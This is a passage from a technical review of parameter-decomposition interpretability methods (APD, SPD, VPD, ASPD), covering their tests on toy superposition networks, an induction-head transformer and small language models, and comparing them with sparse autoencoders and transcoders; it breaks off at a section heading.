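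*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says VPD would probably have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model uses them all on every token. Circuits that the model uses less often are easier to separate, unless it always uses them at the same time.

Zero importance has a different meaning for attention. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that deleting every subcomponent of a head's query-key circuit sets all its scores to zero, so the head stays active and pays equal attention to every available token. Zero importance for the whole circuit therefore means that uniform attention would give the same output.

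Cao and colleagues object more generally that the output of the whole network is a weak guide to what happens inside one matrix, especially in deep models. They found that VPD improved when they also required the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out this requirement because, as with APD, an exact match would include interference that the network doesn't need.

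## Toy networks with known mechanisms

APD, SPD and VPD always return a set of components, even if the network has no separate mechanisms. Low losses don't prove that the components are right, since a lookup table can also reach low losses if the ablations aren't thorough enough. Researchers therefore test the methods on toy networks, whose mechanisms they can work out independently and compare with the components.

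The comparison is weaker if the known answer also guides the choice of settings, as it did for APD's k.

### Features in superposition

The simplest test is the network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is a list of feature values, most of which are zero. W maps the features into fewer dimensions, and Wᵀ maps them back. Both *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* decompose two versions of this network, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten.

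With five features, the columns of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1 and each bias is −0.31. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding the biases and applying the ReLU gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Setting the other four columns of W to zero gives the same output, so the network doesn't need them on this input. The expected mechanisms are therefore the columns of W, each a rank-one matrix that reads one feature.

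Stochastic Parameter Decomposition also includes a harder version, which inserts an identity matrix I so that the network computes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b). A transcoder trained on I could keep lowering its losses by adding more and narrower units. SPD shouldn't do so, because the extra pieces would no longer sum to I. It is expected to find a single mechanism for I, of rank two or ten, that the network uses on nearly every input.

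The table compares each column of W with the component that best matches its direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and a relative length of 1 means they have the same length.

| Network | APD: cosine similarity | APD: relative length | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
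| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with I | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with I | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smallest network, APD succeeded only when it computed attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for W, used five and shrank the rest almost to zero, and this result held across different random seeds. It also split the identity matrix into two pieces in the smaller network and ten in the larger one, as expected.

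These are clear successes, but W is easy to decompose. Each of its weights belongs to exactly one mechanism, so the correct decomposition splits the matrix into its columns.

### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues designed another network to test whether APD could separate mechanisms that share neurons. The network has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero. A fixed random matrix assigns each input a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and writes back to it, and the transpose of the fixed matrix converts the stream into 100 outputs. Output i should equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual stream already carries xᵢ, so the MLP has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

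The trained network had a lower loss than it would have had by giving 50 functions a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. It used several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation.

They expected the MLP's input matrix to contain one mechanism per function, and both methods found this. To check the match, they calculated each neuron's contribution to function i by multiplying how strongly it reads input i by how strongly it writes to output i. The component for each function used roughly the same neurons as the original network. SPD's match was closer, partly because APD's components were again too short.

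Braun and colleagues also deleted random halves of APD's components. The output changed only slightly when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, and much more when they deleted those components. On some inputs, however, the error was large even when they kept the right components, because some of the deleted components also performed part of a second function.

The two methods disagreed about the MLP's output matrix. APD split it into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 pieces that were nearly all important on every input, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. The researchers had been unsure which answer to expect, so they had no independent answer to check either result against.

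SPD's result also depended on the coefficient of its importance penalty. If the coefficient was too high, SPD split the output matrix into about one piece per function, much as APD had. If it was too low, several pieces of the input matrix were important for the same function. The high setting also increased the output errors, which is a reason to reject it even without knowing the network's true mechanisms.

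### Mechanisms spread over several layers

Splitting the neurons across several MLPs makes the same task a test of whether a method finds mechanisms that span layers. Each function should have one component with a part in every input matrix, and a single large component should cover all the output matrices.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 functions, two MLPs of 25 neurons | Mostly one component per function, but more components served two functions than with one MLP | 100 components across the input matrices, and one of rank 50 across the output matrices |
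| 102 functions, three MLPs of 17 neurons | Struggled because of its sensitivity to settings | 102 components across the input matrices, and one of rank 51 across the output matrices |

SPD's results varied with the random seed in both networks. In the network with two MLPs, its pieces contributed slightly more to each function than the original weights did, for reasons its inventors didn't understand.

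The researchers joined SPD's pieces from different layers themselves, by presenting one input at a time and noting which pieces were important.

### An induction head

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* tests SPD on attention. Its toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each, no MLPs and a 16-dimensional residual stream. It receives 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token, s, appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the network must predict the token m that followed the first s.

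The task requires two steps. In the first layer, the position of m must attend to the s before it and record that m follows s. In the second layer, the final s must attend to m and copy its identity. SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each matrix and used very few of them.

| Matrix | Pieces used | Where they were important |
|---|---|---|
| First query matrix | 1 | m |
| First key matrix | 1 | first s, and sometimes elsewhere |
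| First value matrix | 1 | first s |
| Second query matrix | 1 | final s |
| Second key matrix | 1 | m |
| Second value matrix | 11 | m, about five at a time |

The positions match the two expected steps. The first key piece appears to line up each token with the position after it. When the researchers removed positional information from the query at m, attention from m to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09. They believe the second value matrix needs more pieces because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, whereas the first only has to signal that s was there. SPD needed fewer pieces than a procedure that removed singular directions one at a time.

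The known circuit doesn't determine how many pieces the second value matrix should have, so the figure of 11 can't be checked. The decomposed model's predictions matched the original's almost exactly (KL divergence 0.0001), but its first-layer attention pattern did not (0.385). This difference may be harmless, since only the attention at m matters for the answer and removing unneeded query and key pieces makes attention uniform elsewhere. Still, a close match in the output can hide differences inside the network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* acknowledges that the true mechanisms are difficult to establish even for a transformer this small.

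### How noise helped the compressed-computation network

Braun and colleagues avoided calling their 50-neuron network an example of computation in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than a network has neurons. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than the theory predicted. In June 2025, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network's advantage came from an accidental feature of its design.

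The 100 input directions are random, so they aren't quite orthogonal. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in absolute value. When one input is present, the residual stream adds small unwanted amounts to the other outputs, and the MLP has to cancel them while it computes the ReLU functions. It must therefore produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the "mixing matrix" M = I − EEᵀ contains the corrections and the rows of E are the 100 directions.

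A network that computed half the functions perfectly and output zero for the rest would have an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per function. The trained network reached about 0.06. The 1/12 follows from the distribution of the inputs. When an input is present, it is negative half the time, and its ReLU is then zero. Otherwise it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3. Outputting zero for a function therefore gives an average loss of 1/6, and doing so for half the functions gives an average of 1/12 across all of them.

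Bhagat and colleagues trained simpler networks directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them vary M. With M set to zero, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.083. As they increased the size of a random M, the loss at first fell almost in proportion to that size, then rose again once M became large. A random symmetric M gave almost the same results as the original embedding.

Braun and colleagues had thought the residual connection might only help training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training without M. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher, so the solution itself relied on M.

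Having to correct errors makes the task easier. For a single positive input, the correct MLP output is that input times a column of I + M. Fifty neurons can reproduce at most 50 independent directions of this 100-by-100 matrix. When M is zero, the matrix treats all directions equally, so the network loses half of the target whichever directions it reproduces. With the random embedding, the eigenvalues of I + M range from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the network can lose less by reproducing the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The trained neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions where M has positive eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from a factorisation of the matrix. These beat 0.083 but did worse than the trained weights, and the researchers have not fully worked out the trained solution.

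APD and SPD may still have described this network correctly, since it responds to all 100 inputs in much the same way. But the result is no longer evidence that they can separate circuits that compute in superposition. Splitting the input matrix was also easier than it seemed. Because the 100 input directions are linearly independent, the matrix can be split exactly into pieces that each respond to only one input, much like cutting W into columns. The networks with two and three MLPs have the same task and the same kind of embedding, so the same doubt probably applies to them.

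### Whether the weights of mechanisms add up

Linear parameter decomposition depends on weight linearity, the assumption that the weights of separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the whole network. Researchers working on these methods disagree about how far this assumption holds.

Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, along unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, and multiplies its input by W = 5I. We might look for three rank-one pieces, each of which reads one feature's direction and multiplies it by 5:

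[5, 0; 0, 0], [1.25, −2.17; −2.17, 3.75] and [1.25, 2.17; 2.17, 3.75].

These sum to 7.5I instead of 5I. Shrinking each piece by a third corrects the sum, but then the first feature's piece multiplies that feature by only 3.33. The other two pieces supply the missing 1.67 because their read vectors overlap with the feature. All three pieces are therefore necessary whenever any one feature is present, so the features can't each have their own component, and under APD, W is a single component.

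There is a good argument for treating W as one component. W contains four numbers, two of them zero. If the plane held a hundred million feature directions, describing W with one piece for each would take vastly more information than W itself. Also, no change to W would remove one feature's piece and leave all the others alone. However, treating W as one component doesn't show which features pass through it.

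The same problem arises on a larger scale in the output matrix of the compressed-computation network. The activations for its 100 inputs lie along 100 directions in a space of 50 neurons. If those directions were evenly spread, 100 pieces that each gave the right output for one input would sum to twice the matrix. Defenders of SPD's single component argue that writing each function's result back separately adds a lot of noise, so a single linear map for all the results works better.

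A more serious doubt is whether mechanisms that share a neuron can work independently. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0.5 when a = 1 and b = 0.5. Deleting the weight for b changes the output to 0, so the weight for a produces none of that output alone. In general, removing one input shifts the threshold at which a ReLU responds to the others. A network's weights would have to be quite special for each mechanism to work without the rest.

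The objection is weaker if a and b are rarely present together, because deleting the weight for b has no effect when b is zero. One could also relax the assumption. It might be possible to remove any mechanism by changing the weights, for example by adjusting the neuron's threshold when b is removed, even if the required changes aren't additive. APD, SPD and VPD couldn't find mechanisms of this kind.

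The main argument for weight linearity comes from hand-designed networks. In known constructions for running many small circuits inside a larger network, the circuits' weights sum to the weights of the whole network. The circuits interfere because the weights of one respond slightly to the activations of another, but each circuit still has its own vector in parameter space. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs a one-layer MLP that computes the logical AND of every pair of features (4,950 pairs for 100 features) to within a small error.

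Such circuits can outnumber the neurons, but not the weights. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. Ignoring constant factors, the minimum for 10,000 features would be about 300 neurons and 92,000 weights. This bound is compatible with each circuit having its own weights, but it doesn't show that trained networks are built that way.

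Trained networks can differ from designed ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with a limited number of neurons to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The networks learned dense circuits, whereas Hänni and colleagues had proposed sparse codes. Dense circuits, in which most neurons help compute most outputs, are a harder case for weight linearity because so many functions share each neuron's threshold.

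### The ping-pong construction

A decomposition can group circuits wrongly even if their weights add up to the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a construction called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same origin neurons or the same target neurons. The eight matrices in a group therefore sum to a matrix of rank one, so a single subcomponent can replace them.

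Each input needs one important piece whether or not the circuits are merged, so the importance penalty doesn't favour separating them. The merged pieces also pass the ablation tests, because each input doesn't need the other seven. SPD could therefore reach its lowest loss with eight pieces that each combine eight unrelated circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a theoretical construction to motivate VPD's frequency penalty, but they don't report running VPD on it. Suppose each of 64 circuits is active on 100 of 6,400 tokens. If the circuits are merged into eight pieces, each important on 800 tokens, the total penalty is about 61,700. Separating them into 64 pieces reduces it to about 42,600, or by roughly three per token. The reduction is close to three because the penalty per token grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens on which a piece is important, and log₂8 = 3.

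### A trained network that computes in superposition

A convincing test would need a trained network that computes in superposition by an algorithm researchers already understand. A modified version of the compressed-computation network, published in 2026, comes close. It keeps the 100 inputs and 50 neurons but removes the residual connection, so there is no mixing matrix to exploit. Training minimises the fourth power of the errors instead of their squares.

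The exponent determines whether a network does better to spread its errors or concentrate them. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one of two outputs or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors total 1 and 1.28 respectively, so the network does better to ignore one output. The fourth powers total 1 and 0.82, so it does better to compute both imperfectly. In the experiments, the network trained with squared errors learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, the errors were nearly equal across all 100 functions, and every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave the same kind of solution.

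The researchers could also explain most of how the network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix identifies the input from that set. When they moved one input's activations onto a second input's neurons, the largest output was the second input's in every pair they tested. Given the sets of neurons, three numbers describe a network whose loss is only 13% higher than the trained network's. They are a weight for neurons inside a set, a weight for those outside it, and a scale for the output.

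The network's designers intend to use it to test parameter decomposition, but their results don't include such a test. Knowing the algorithm won't settle every question about the correct components. The input matrix has one column per input, so a method could again succeed on it by cutting it into columns. It is also unclear whether the output matrix should count as one mechanism or 100. The ping-pong construction has more circuits than its matrices have rows or columns. None of the trained toy networks decomposed so far has had this property. A trained network with this property and several layers would be a much harder test of whether these methods can find mechanisms that share weights.

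## Decomposing trained language models

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a trained language model, so researchers can't check its components against a known answer as they do for toy networks. Instead, they test whether the components reproduce the model's predictions, whether the supposedly unimportant ones are dispensable, and whether the inputs on which a component is active have anything in common.

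### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, published in November 2025, describes an early attempt to apply SPD to a pretrained language model. The researchers decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each.

The two sentences need only a small part of the model, so training can turn the unused subcomponents into a new mechanism that produces the same answers as the original model. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could simply write "golf" into the residual stream. To discourage this, each training step replaced a random subset of layers and left the original weights in the others. A shortcut in the last layer is then unreliable, because that layer may be running on its original weights.

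The researchers found 96 active subcomponents across the two sentences. In the first MLP, two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To test them, the researchers edited the original model. For a subcomponent with unit write direction û and unit read direction v̂, they subtracted (ûᵀWv̂)ûv̂ᵀ from the weight matrix W, so that an input along v̂ no longer produced output along û. This made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on its recall of unrelated facts. For Bryant, the drop was largest when they removed the directions for both parts of his name. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" to a prompt about the most famous athlete in golf.

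The edits were selective, but they may have damaged the model's recognition of the names rather than the link from each name to a sport. Asking the edited model for other facts about the same two athletes would help show which happened. The decomposition also had to reproduce only two sentences, so it doesn't show how well SPD can account for GPT-2's behaviour on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that no one applying SPD had measured whether the output survives ablations chosen to do the most damage.

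### All 24 matrices of a small transformer

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose every attention and MLP matrix in a four-layer, 67-million-weight transformer that they had trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training (their average causal importance was above one in a million). On an average token, 205 had a causal importance above zero.

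SVD would split the same 24 matrices into 768 pieces each, or 18,432 in total. VPD could have used more, but it used about half that number overall. Individual matrices could still contain superposition, because the pieces were unevenly distributed, with 3,709 in use in the first layer and only 848 in the second.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when the subcomponents replace its matrices. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder Δ. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing uniformly among about 15 tokens, and a loss of 3.02 to choosing among about 20.

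| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 kept whole, the rest deleted | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| The same with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 kept whole, the rest deleted | 3.02 | 8.0% |

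The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used at the point in training when it had the same loss. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a rise of 0.01 at the end is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The percentages therefore help to show that a small increase in loss can mean a real drop in ability, but they don't measure the share of the model's mechanisms that VPD has found.

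Keeping every piece whole tests only whether the pieces sum to nearly the right weights, a test SVD would pass perfectly. Random masks test more, but they leave an unimportant piece at half its size on average, so much of the supposedly unnecessary computation remains. Deleting the unimportant pieces is a more direct test of whether 205 pieces are enough for a typical prediction. The remaining pieces preserve much of the model's ability, but the reduced model performs only as well as the original did after about 12% of its training. Raising the importance threshold for keeping a piece from 0 to 0.1 makes almost no difference, so pieces with very low importance contribute little.

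These masks are not chosen to do damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful masks that the predicted importances allow, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model typically gives tokens that are likely under the original model a little under half their original probability. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps, the masked model is far worse than a uniform guess because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

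Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential, and the decomposition fails VPD's own strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness. Such combinations must be rare, or random masks would have done much more harm. But the search had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in the batch, so interference peculiar to a single text can't easily explain the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better search during training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

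### Attention as pairs of pieces

Attention heads are awkward to analyze individually when several of them perform a function together. VPD decomposes the matrices of all the heads in a layer together, so a single piece can include weights from every head. In the model's second attention layer, VPD found 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces in use. The examples below come from this layer, and a label such as q:316 means piece 316 of its query matrix.

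Because the query and key matrices are sums of rank-one pieces, a head's score for an earlier token is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score(i, j) = Σ (v_c · x_i)(u_c · R u_d)(v_d · x_j),

where c runs over the query pieces and d over the key pieces. The activations at the current and earlier tokens are x_i and x_j, and u_c and u_d are the parts of the write vectors that belong to this head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, because the model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. The first and last factors depend on the text. The middle one depends only on the weights, the head and the distance. For 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, there are 720 pairs.

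If u_c and u_d are both (1, 0) in one head, and R rotates vectors by 30 degrees for each token of distance, the middle factor is about 0.87 at one token, 0 at three and −1 at six. With activations of 4 and 3, the two pieces together add about 10.4 to the score of the previous token, add nothing to the score of the token three places back, and subtract 12 from the score of the token six places back. A real head combines many such rotations at different speeds.

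Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this layer, head 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads do the same to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that q:316 and k:329 were responsible, because they are the largest query and key pieces and important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The middle factor for this pair is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and in other heads.

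To test this, they deleted query pieces one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Deleting q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while deleting any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good causal evidence that a single piece supports the behaviour in several heads.

However, q:316 also works with other key pieces. With k:119, which is important on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, it makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Deleting q:316 therefore removes more than the previous-token behaviour. A more specific test subtracts only the q:316 and k:329 term from the scores. On the researchers' example prompts, this too eliminated attention to recent tokens in the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Both tests measure attention patterns, so they don't show how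 much the behaviour matters for the model's predictions.

A more selective piece, q:308, shows why activation and causal importance can differ. It activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs, such as "seems". But it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is", because a query piece has little effect without a matching key. The main matches for q:308 are k:218, which is active on "it", and k:485, which is most active on "there" and also responds to "here" and "it". The detector is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

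### Tracing a pronoun

To follow a computation through several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs. The nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens, and an edge estimates how much one directly affects another. They calculated it as

(gradient of the later piece's activation with respect to the earlier one's) × (earlier piece's activation) × (earlier piece's causal importance).

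They blocked the gradient from passing through any other subcomponent, so that the estimate covers only the direct effect.

In one of their examples, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Hundreds of subcomponents are active on such a prompt, so the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, as in VPD, and once with only the importances themselves as masks. The table shows the probability of "her" when each resulting graph determines which subcomponents the masks may shrink.

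| How the graph was found | Pieces in the graph | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| With importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces of the small graph form two paths, which closely match the strongest paths in the large graph. The first starts at "princess", passes through both matrices of the first MLP, and uses the value and output matrices of the last attention layer to carry gender information to "lost". The query and key pieces involved are important on nearly every token, so this transfer seems to be part of general previous-token attention. Deleting the path's last piece from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The second path starts at "lost" and uses the third MLP to make an object pronoun more likely after the verb.

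This explanation is incomplete. The six pieces also predict "her" in another sentence, "The lady lost her crown", but they make it much more likely than the original model does, which suggests that the graph leaves out computations that favour other words. The procedure encourages such omissions because it rewards a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the original model's 0.586. Adversarial masks reveal the problem by restoring harmful combinations of the omitted pieces. Even the graph with 150 pieces isn't fully robust, since its probability for "her" falls to 0.443 under these masks.

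The robust graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the graph for "princess". The small graph again has six pieces, but those that carry gender are less specific and are active in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six pieces, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

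A second case study, on closing an angle bracket, shows how much the choice of masks can change a conclusion. Deleting the relevant output pieces of the second attention layer from the original model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the same pieces were deleted from the graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 with importances as masks. Someone using only the last test would conclude that the bracket prediction didn't need this attention layer.

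Even a fully robust attribution graph would not explain the computation. Suppose two pieces each contribute 2 to a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 3). The neuron's output is 1, and its gradient with respect to each contribution is 1, so both edges have a strength of 2. The graph doesn't show that removing either contribution would lower the output to 0, and one can't use it to calculate the output on a different input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show where information flows but not the functions that connect the nodes, so one can't compute the model's output from a graph alone. Their preliminary measurements suggest that subcomponents interact more simply in MLP neurons than they could in the worst case.

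### Using activation features to select the pieces

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which Cao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains the active pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output. It works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream and produces a long list of features, of which an average of 32 per token are above zero.
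2. A decoder reconstructs the residual stream from these features, as in a sparse autoencoder.
3. The same features switch the rank-one pieces of the matrix on and off. Piece c is on only if feature c is above zero, and it then contributes (v_c · x)u_c to the matrix's output.
4. Training reduces the errors in both reconstructions.

If only features 3 and 17 are above zero, the predicted output is (v₃ · x)u₃ + (v₁₇ · x)u₁₇. The strength of feature 3 doesn't affect how much its piece contributes, which depends on the separate read vector v₃. In an ordinary transcoder, a single vector both determines when a unit is active and reads its input.

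ASPD's training, like a transcoder's, doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original weights, so ASPD isn't strictly a parameter decomposition.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models: the first MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion weights), and an attention output matrix from a middle layer of Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion weights). They trained every decomposition themselves, including the VPD ones, on 2 billion tokens.

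They measured how interpretable the pieces were using intruder detection. Llama-3.3-70B was given four excerpts in which a piece is active and one in which a different piece is active, and had to pick the odd one out. The task is easy if the four excerpts share a recognisable theme, and guessing gives a score of 0.2. The different piece is active about as often as the first, so frequency doesn't reveal the answer. The model made ten attempts for each of 200 pieces per method.

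| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, counting only importances above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with the matrix's output added to its loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Both changes to VPD | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

ASPD did much better than VPD on all three matrices, but on the Qwen matrix it did no better than a transcoder. On the Gemma matrix, VPD scored exactly at chance, and its pieces tended to be active on the same tokens. The sets of tokens on which two pieces were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

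A result at chance shows that this run of VPD found nothing recognisable, but the comparison can't establish why. VPD may struggle with depth or with decomposing one matrix in isolation, or it may need different settings. Cao and colleagues used the same coefficient for VPD's importance penalty in all three models, even though this setting needs careful tuning. They also tried a version that adjusted the penalty automatically during training, but it too performed poorly on the two larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD pieces from their own four-layer model scored about as well as ordinary transcoder units once they ignored importances below 0.1.

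Intruder detection is also biased towards ASPD. It tests whether a piece is active in similar contexts, and in ASPD a feature trained to describe the residual stream determines when each piece is active. A high score could therefore reflect a good sparse autoencoder, even if the attached weights had no clear role.

A second test addresses this by examining what each piece writes to the matrix's output. Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on that output and found the feature that each piece affected most. The judge then rated how similar the piece's excerpts were to the feature's, on a scale from 1 to 3. On the three matrices, in the table's order, ASPD's ratings exceeded those for random pairs by 1.02, 0.30 and 0.61. VPD's margins were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. ASPD's weights therefore seem to have effects related to the features that switch them on, though the relation is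 weak for Gemma.

Neither test checks whether every combination of inactive pieces is dispensable. Cao and colleagues left VPD's ablation loss out of ASPD but still think it is important because it encourages pieces that one can edit independently. They leave combining the two methods to future work.

Fitting one matrix well is a much weaker result than decomposing a whole model, because small errors in many matrices can add up. For example, Yan and colleagues had to retrain their sparse factors when they replaced all 48 matrices of GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all of that model's matrices together (72, because they counted the query, key and value matrices separately). This produced 442,368 pieces, with about 2,300 active on each token.

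They used the result to study the known circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must answer "Mary" rather than "John". In one head that helps the model avoid repeating "John", deleting one query piece and one key piece from the weights greatly weakened the attention pattern responsible. They also traced connections from this head back to pieces in earlier heads that detect repeated names. Some pieces were less specific than the computation they were supposed to explain. For example, one responded to the token after any name, although the circuit needs to distinguish the token after "John". The deletion shows that the two pieces matter for a head whose role was already known, but it does not show that all 442,368 pieces together reproduce GPT-2's predictions.

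## Parameter components against activation features

In Cao and colleagues' tests, activation features were better than VPD at selecting interpretable pieces of a matrix. This result weakens the case for looking for a network's parts in its weights, an approach that gained support partly through criticism of activation features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the limitations of sparse dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs and transcoders, among the field's unsolved problems. Critics say that activation dictionaries may describe the data more than the network, that their contents depend on their size, that they don't explain how features are arranged, and that transcoders replace the network with a function of a different form.

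### Features of the data and features of the model

In Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai distinguish features of the activations, which help to explain the statistical structure of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They think that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations.

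Suppose every activation is the sum of one of ten colour directions and one of ten shape directions. A dictionary with 20 entries can describe each activation using two of them. A dictionary with 100 entries, one for each combination such as "red square", needs only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and a sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. But if the next layer depends only on colour, the model's feature is "red" rather than "red square".

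In the same example, a researcher who allows 20 dictionary entries finds colours and shapes, while one who allows 100 finds combinations. This is feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a general one as the dictionary grows. Researchers can't tell from the reconstruction error which description matches the network.

The argument shows that one layer's activations alone can't settle the question. This doesn't mean we have to decompose the weights, because we could also check which directions the next layer reads, or use gradients, as the local interaction basis does. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reply apparently by a co-author agrees that this is "not a knockdown argument".

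### Interpretable features in random networks

If SAE features mostly describe the data, an SAE should also find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of several random versions. For some versions, they replaced each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and for another they used the model's weights from before training.

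A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features sampled from each SAE. It was then given examples with certain tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those tokens. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

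A random network still assigns the same initial vector to every occurrence of the word "December", so an SAE can find a "December" feature even though the network has learned nothing about months. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if later features were more abstract. In random models, it stayed low, and features tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

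So the SAEs did find something different in the trained models, but the interpretability score barely reflected the difference. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Korznikov and others: SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Both findings are stronger evidence against the usual scores than against SAEs themselves. Parameter decomposition could have a similar problem, since a piece that responds to a single token would easily pass intruder detection, the main interpretability test for VPD. Decomposing a random network would be a useful control for VPD too.

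### The arrangement of features

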